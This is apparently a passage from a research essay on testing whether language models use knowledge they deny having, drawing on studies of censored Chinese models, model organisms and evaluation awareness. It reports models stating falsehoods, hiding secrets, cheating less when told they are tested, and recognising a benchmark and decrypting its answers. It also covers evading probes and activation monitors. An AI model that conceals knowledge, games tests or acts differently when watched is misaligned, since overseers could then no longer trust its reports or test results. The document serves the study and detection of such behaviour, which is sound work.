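In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these subjects, the models refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. Few of these responses are denials in the strict sense of claiming not to know. The models also sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

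The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 censored subjects and compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They mainly tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten replies per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after it was fine-tuned on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The training could not have taught it those facts, so it must have known them already.

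Two other methods needed no training. One put 16 correctly answered general questions before the sensitive one. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasts a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one. Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped too, so some of these methods may disrupt the censorship rather than encourage honesty.

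Having the model write the user's lines revealed the user's sex almost every time in the Gemma copies, but it made the answers of Qwen3-32B and the smaller model less honest than usual. Qwen3-32B mostly wrote another censored answer, while the smaller model usually stopped after a few words. A method that works on a model organism may therefore fail on a model whose concealment comes from commercial training.

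Both censored models could also judge the accuracy of their own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did, provided the researchers presented the answers as another model's. The researchers also trained probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, one following an instruction to give accurate information and the other an instruction to give false information. These probes take less compute to run than self-grading, and they did about as well in the smaller model but worse in the larger one.

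Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased worked less well. Qwen3-32B confessed after too many truthful answers, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A high criterion for confessing cannot explain this reversal, so the smaller model may have been actively avoiding the truth. However, the question also asked about bias, and a model trained on censored material may classify a truthful account of Tiananmen Square as biased. Asking only about accuracy would help to separate these explanations.

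### When the tester doesn't know what to look for

All of these checks start with information that the tester already suspects is important. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect concealment without knowing which subject was being hidden. They made models hide what they knew about a subject, such as athletes or wars, through training or instructions in the prompt. Then they collected short stories on unrelated themes from these models and from unaltered ones, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

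The classifier was right 98% of the time for trained concealment but 63% for prompted concealment, where chance is 50%. On models and subjects it had not seen, it still detected trained concealment reliably but failed to detect prompted concealment in most cases. Its success with trained concealment is probably weak evidence that it can detect concealment itself, because the training had also made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive, and the classifier could have detected that instead.

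Prompted concealment left no such damage and was harder to detect in larger models. For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even when trained on stories from the model being tested. It labelled every story the same way, and making it larger didn't help.

Holtzman and West found the opposite trend with secret words, which leaked more from larger models. The main difference is probably that their readers knew which words to look for. An instruction to hide knowledge of athletes also has little bearing on a story about something else, so the stories may have contained no sign of concealment. The result from the stories is strong evidence against screening a large model's ordinary writing for concealment in general, but not against testing for a particular secret.

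A tester can also discover an influence by experiment instead of planting it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edit the prompts to see what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not describe what they did. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

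The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders or natural-language descriptions of activations did not improve the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. They almost never mentioned that the feature caused the behaviour, which editing the prompt tests directly.

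### Why a model might deny a real influence

A model would need information about what it would have answered without a suggestion to recognise that the suggestion changed its answer. The researchers can see both answers, but the model has produced only one. It may therefore write "RELIED ON: none" without withholding anything, because it has no access to information showing that the suggestion mattered. Or it may have such information but habitually present its answers as its own. Both explanations fit the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 equally well.

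The work on censored models suggests a way to test whether a model that denies being influenced by a suggestion can recognise that influence. A tester could show the model the question, the suggestion and its own answer, present them as another model's work, and ask whether the suggestion influenced the answer. If the model detects the influence there but denies it when the answer is presented as its own, an inability to recognise the influence does not explain the denial. If it misses the influence in both cases, it may be unable to recognise it. Detecting the influence would not prove that the model had observed its own processing, since it could have inferred the influence from the text, as an outside reader might.

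## Where does the comparison between patients and models break down?

A tester who doubts a model's denial can do things that no psychologist could do with D.B., such as erase all memory of a test and run it again. But several tests for patients measure something a model doesn't have, such as sweat or a reaction time. Models have also learned from text that describes these tests.

### What is easier with a model

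Patients get practised, get tired and work out what an experiment is about, but a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone has given it a memory. The tester can also copy a conversation at any point and give the direct test in one copy and the indirect test in the other, so the tests can't influence each other.

Extra trials have limits, though, because asking the same question 1,000 times gives a precise result only for that wording. Similarly, hundreds of answers about the same 15 stories provide less information about a model than answers about hundreds of different stories.

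With many models, the tester also has the advantage of seeing the exact probability of "yes", whereas a patient's answer reveals little about how close the decision was. Suppose a model that has learned a fact gives "yes" a probability between 0.1% and 0.5% when asked whether it knows the fact, and a copy that never learned it gives between 0.01% and 0.05%. Both will deny it almost every time, but the ranges don't overlap, so the tester can use the probabilities to tell the copies apart. Something unrelated to the fact could also make one copy slightly more likely to say yes, so the tester has to compare the copies on other yes-or-no questions too.

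Researchers can use a copy of the model that never learned a fact as a control. Psychologists can compare a patient's blind field with the sighted one, or the patient with other people, but they can't test the same brain without the information. This advantage mostly applies to facts that researchers have added themselves. A model learns a fact in pretraining along with billions of others, and training a large model again without that fact would be very expensive.

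### What has no clear counterpart

Most of the patients had normal abilities before their lesions, so researchers know they could once report the kind of information they now deny having. A model may never have been able to report the knowledge it uses.

Researchers have tried two substitutes for a lesion. One is to reset a known component, as Macar's team did with the gates in Gemma. This measures what the component contributes to the model's report, but somebody has to find it first. The other is unlearning with methods such as RMU, which resembles a lesion because it disrupts a few layers and leaves the other weights alone. But the tests on RMU models measured whether knowledge had survived, not whether it still influenced the models' behaviour, so they have no equivalent of D.B.'s reaching. Farah's damaged network also shows that damage in one place can look like the loss of a separate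 system.

It is even harder to find a model equivalent for an involuntary bodily response. Skin conductance gives the examiner a signal separate from speech, and the examiner knows in advance that a significant detail should produce more sweat. Word probabilities don't provide a separate signal, because they measure how close the model came to giving a different reply. Training that makes a secret word unlikely therefore also hides it from this measure.

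Signals at middle layers are a better substitute. They come from an earlier stage of the computation and can contain information that the last layers remove, as happened when Qwen denied an injection. But the tester usually has to learn from examples what the signal looks like in each model. Training can also make the signal less involuntary. Researchers have already trained a model to make its activations harder for probes to read.

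Reaction time has no direct equivalent because a model normally uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the choice. Lee and Lai instead counted reasoning tokens, which measure how much a model writes before it answers, but some of that writing may be checking an instruction that looks odd. The layer at which an answer first becomes readable is probably a closer match, because it measures how much processing the answer needed.

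Schmidt argues that quick pointing movements might measure unconscious processing directly, but this argument doesn't carry over to language models. The first wave of activity from a visual stimulus reaches most areas of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for later areas to send signals back to earlier ones. Several theories hold that awareness requires this feedback. If they are right, a movement driven by the first wave would reflect only unconscious information. A language model computes each token from the first layer to the last without feedback, whether it is producing advice about iron or a denial. The tester therefore can't use the absence of feedback to identify which information the model is able to report.

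### What is harder with a model

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial is partly evidence about its training. D.B. had no such training in how to describe his vision. Patients also have little reason to hide that they saw a light, whereas a model may have learned to withhold information or been instructed to do so. A test designed for suspects can therefore suit a model better than one designed for patients.

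Models have also read about the tests. When Lee and Lai gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a version of the Implicit Association Test, it sometimes recognised the test. A more serious problem arose with BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Test answers also leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them while searching. If a tester publishes a set of true details and decoys, later models may recognise the true details only because they have read which ones are true, just as an innocent suspect might recognise details of a crime from a newspaper.

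### Traces of narrow training

Most of the strongest results come from model organisms, which researchers fine-tune on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training can make a model's secret unrealistically easy to find.

The researchers studied 33 model organisms, made by fine-tuning seven models. Some had learned false information, such as bad advice on baking cakes, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or to hide a word in a guessing game. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which were unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

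When the researchers translated these averages into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. For one of the cake models, the list included "Culinary". The averages should have revealed little about a model's special subject if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handled that subject. Adding the average difference back into a model's activations, at greater strength, made the model write text like its training data even when the prompt was about something else.

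The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each model's training had been about. With these readings and up to five questions to the model, the agent identified the broad subject for 30 of the 33 models. Without the readings, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without them.

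Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along its average difference from the original model, and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their training text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This would be expected if the trace is a constant bias rather than knowledge that the model uses when relevant.

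The bias undermines the conclusion as well as the success rate, because a trace that is always present doesn't show that the model is using its secret knowledge. Broad, chatbot-style training left few or no such traces, so success on a narrowly trained model organism is weak evidence that the same method will work on a commercial model.

Mixing even one unrelated text into the training data for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably, but it also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the intended false facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in unrelated text for two of their three kinds of model, which still learned their secrets, so this objection applies less to their results than to most. The problem doesn't arise with the censored Chinese models, because their developers, rather than the researchers, trained them to conceal things.

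### Recognising a test without saying so

The second threat is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently during tests can pass a test and still use the hidden knowledge elsewhere.

Models seldom mention that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge looked for signs of awareness in 3,000 samples from each of six models and found none in more than 93.9% of them. It also reports that probes could separate tests from ordinary use in the activations of models of different sizes and designs. Test questions and ordinary requests differ in wording, and a probe may detect only that, so these results don't show that the models silently recognised most of the tests.

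Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested can give a different result from waiting for it to say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

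Opus 4.6 often gave the right answer when asked, so this is silence rather than denial. The question may also have prompted a suspicion the model didn't have during the test. The detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates.

Donnelly's team wanted to be able to tell, for each prompt, whether a model had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on replies edited to keep the symbol but remove any discussion of tests from the reasoning. A system prompt told the finished model that it belonged to this family.

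The model put the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known set of exam questions, but its reasoning mentioned a test question for 17% of them. When the prompt said this was not an evaluation, the model almost stopped using the symbol, even on the same exam questions. When the prompt said it was an evaluation, the model's use of the symbol on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%.

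However, the symbol is an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had written that a question looked like an exam, but not on those where Qwen had suspected a test of its intentions. The symbol rarely appeared in tasks that required tool use, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They used linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (a relative of the logit lens) and Activation Oracles (copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations). They built all three on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median area under the ROC curve was 0.66 for the best linear probe, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the best Activation Oracle. If the scores follow bell curves of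 equal width, a detector at 0.72 that wrongly flags 10% of unmarked replies would catch about a third of the marked ones.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tried ten probes and 22 versions of the lens and picked the best. In one of the four sets, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol almost perfectly (0.97), so a detector could succeed there without finding any awareness. But the label may explain some of the failure. If the symbol mostly means "this looks like an exam question", a probe for a broader suspicion of being tested would not match it well.

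### What developers report about test awareness

Developers treat a model's awareness of being tested as a limit on the results in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail and murder. The model had often said it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the tests in which it didn't say so.

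By 2026, Anthropic was checking models' activations for unspoken awareness of being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in test conversations. In 6.5% of turns, the internal readings showed awareness that the model did not express. In 0.8%, the model expressed awareness that the readings did not show, and in 0.3% both signs appeared. The readings therefore clearly picked up awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model expressed it. That is well above the rate for other turns, so the readings measure something relevant, but they probably miss a lot.

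Some newer models express awareness of being tested more often than their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

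The more important question is whether awareness changes what a model does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score how strongly internal readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of test conversations reached the threshold for such a link, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the model's system card gives little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Finding a test and a choice in the same reading also doesn't prove that one caused the other. Repeating the test with the internal signs of awareness suppressed would be more informative, and the system card for Mythos Preview has a section on Anthropic's use of this kind of intervention.

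In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. Adding one line to the prompt, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. The line may also have worked as a hint not to cheat. But the result suggests that a recent model can behave much better when it knows its behaviour is being tested, and a model might hide its use of denied knowledge in the same way.

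### How the methods compare

These threats affect the methods differently. In the table, "covert tests" are those adapted from psychology, including forced choices, priming, recognition among decoys and relearning. Dingeto's recognition test belongs in two columns because it includes decoys but uses a probe to read the answer.

| | Covert tests | Probes | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts and replies for most; the weights for relearning | Activations, usually with labelled examples and sometimes an earlier copy of the model | Prompts and replies, with many repeats |
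| What a positive result shows | The model can select the information, or the information affects another task | The activations contain the information, whether or not the model uses it | Changing the information changes the answer, and the model's account omits or contradicts this |
| Typical false positives | The model infers the answer from the options; the question contains a clue | The probe detects the topic, a template or a trace of narrow training | Answers change by chance; a short reply leaves out its reasons |
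| Typical false negatives | The task leaves too little choice; the model steers away from the secret or recognises the test | The model can refuse without using the information; the information has an unfamiliar form | The influence is too weak to change the answer; the tester doesn't know what to vary |

### A test protocol

A tester can combine these methods so that each step addresses a different explanation of the denial. The Gemma copies, which use the user's sex but deny knowing it, are one example.

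The tester first chooses the fact and writes down which answers will count as using it and which as denying it. If the tester picked the most striking questions afterwards, a gap between use and denial could appear by chance. The tester should use a separate set of questions to establish that the denial is reliable.

The next step is to build three control copies of the model. One is trained on the fact that the user is a woman, another on the fact that the user is a man, and the third on the same amount of text that states neither. All three are also trained on much more unrelated text, to reduce the traces that Minder's team found. If the first two copies then give different advice in reply to the same question, a clue in the question's wording can't explain the difference. This rules out most versions of the explanation that the model lacks the information and something else guided its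 behaviour.

The direct and indirect tests have to match. Schmidt asks for the same stimuli, the same responses and the same rule linking stimuli to responses. He criticises a priming experiment by Neumann and Klotz in which the rules differed. In the indirect task, people pressed a different key for each of two arrangements of shapes. In the direct task, they pressed one key for both arrangements and the other for a neutral pair, which was probably harder. For Gemma, the direct test could offer "female" or "male" and the indirect test "18 mg" or "8 mg", with the order shuffled in both. This makes it less likely that a direct score is poor only because the question is harder, which could be mistaken for a failure of access.

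Comparing sensitivities (d′) avoids the problem of a high criterion, meaning a reluctance to say yes. Suppose the "female" copy chooses 18 mg 90% of the time and the "male" copy chooses it 10% of the time. The d′ for advice is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. If the same copies answer "female" 60% and 50% of the time, respectively, when asked the user's sex, the d′ for the report is only about 0.25. Reluctance to say yes can't produce this gap, because neither is a yes-or-no question. If a copy refuses to choose, the tester can compare the probabilities of the two options. A d′ reliably below zero for the report would mean that the copies were avoiding the right answer, which is evidence of withholding.

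Decoy questions help to show whether a denial is a stock phrase. The tester asks all three copies the same questions, including some about details that none of them has learned, such as the user's age. If all three deny knowing any of the details, in the same words and equally often, the denials aren't evidence of what they know. If the first two deny knowing the user's sex more often than the third does, a stock phrase doesn't fully explain the denials.

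Researchers can check what the copies have learned by asking about a generic person instead of the user. The "female" copy should still answer 8 mg when asked how much iron a man needs. If it answers 18 mg, it may have learned to recommend that amount without learning anything about the user. When the denied knowledge concerns the model's own behaviour, the equivalent test is to ask about AI models in general.

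The last step is to swap the activation patterns for "female" and "male" while the copy gives its advice. If this changes the advice and random changes of the same size do not, the copy was using the information. Making the same swap during the direct question shows whether the denial depends on that information.

The tester can also remove whatever drives refusals, as Macar's team did in Gemma, and ask for the user's sex again. If the answers become accurate, the copy was withholding the information. If it only claims to know more often, and does so as much for the user's age as for the user's sex, its criterion for claiming knowledge has changed. If neither happens, a failure of access is the best remaining explanation. That conclusion rests on elimination, so it is only as strong as the tester's other attempts to elicit the answer.

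Testers should run the whole procedure in realistic conversations, then repeat it with a line announcing a test. If the results differ, the testers have measured how the model behaves under observation. Replacing the announcement with neutral text of the same length would show whether the announcement itself caused the difference.

Outside auditors can seldom do all of this because, as Cywiński and colleagues note, they generally have access only to a model's inputs and outputs before its release. They can still match the questions, add decoys and vary the prompt, which may be enough to show that a model uses a fact it denies knowing. Without the control copies or the intervention, they usually can't tell whether the model is withholding the fact or is unable to report it.
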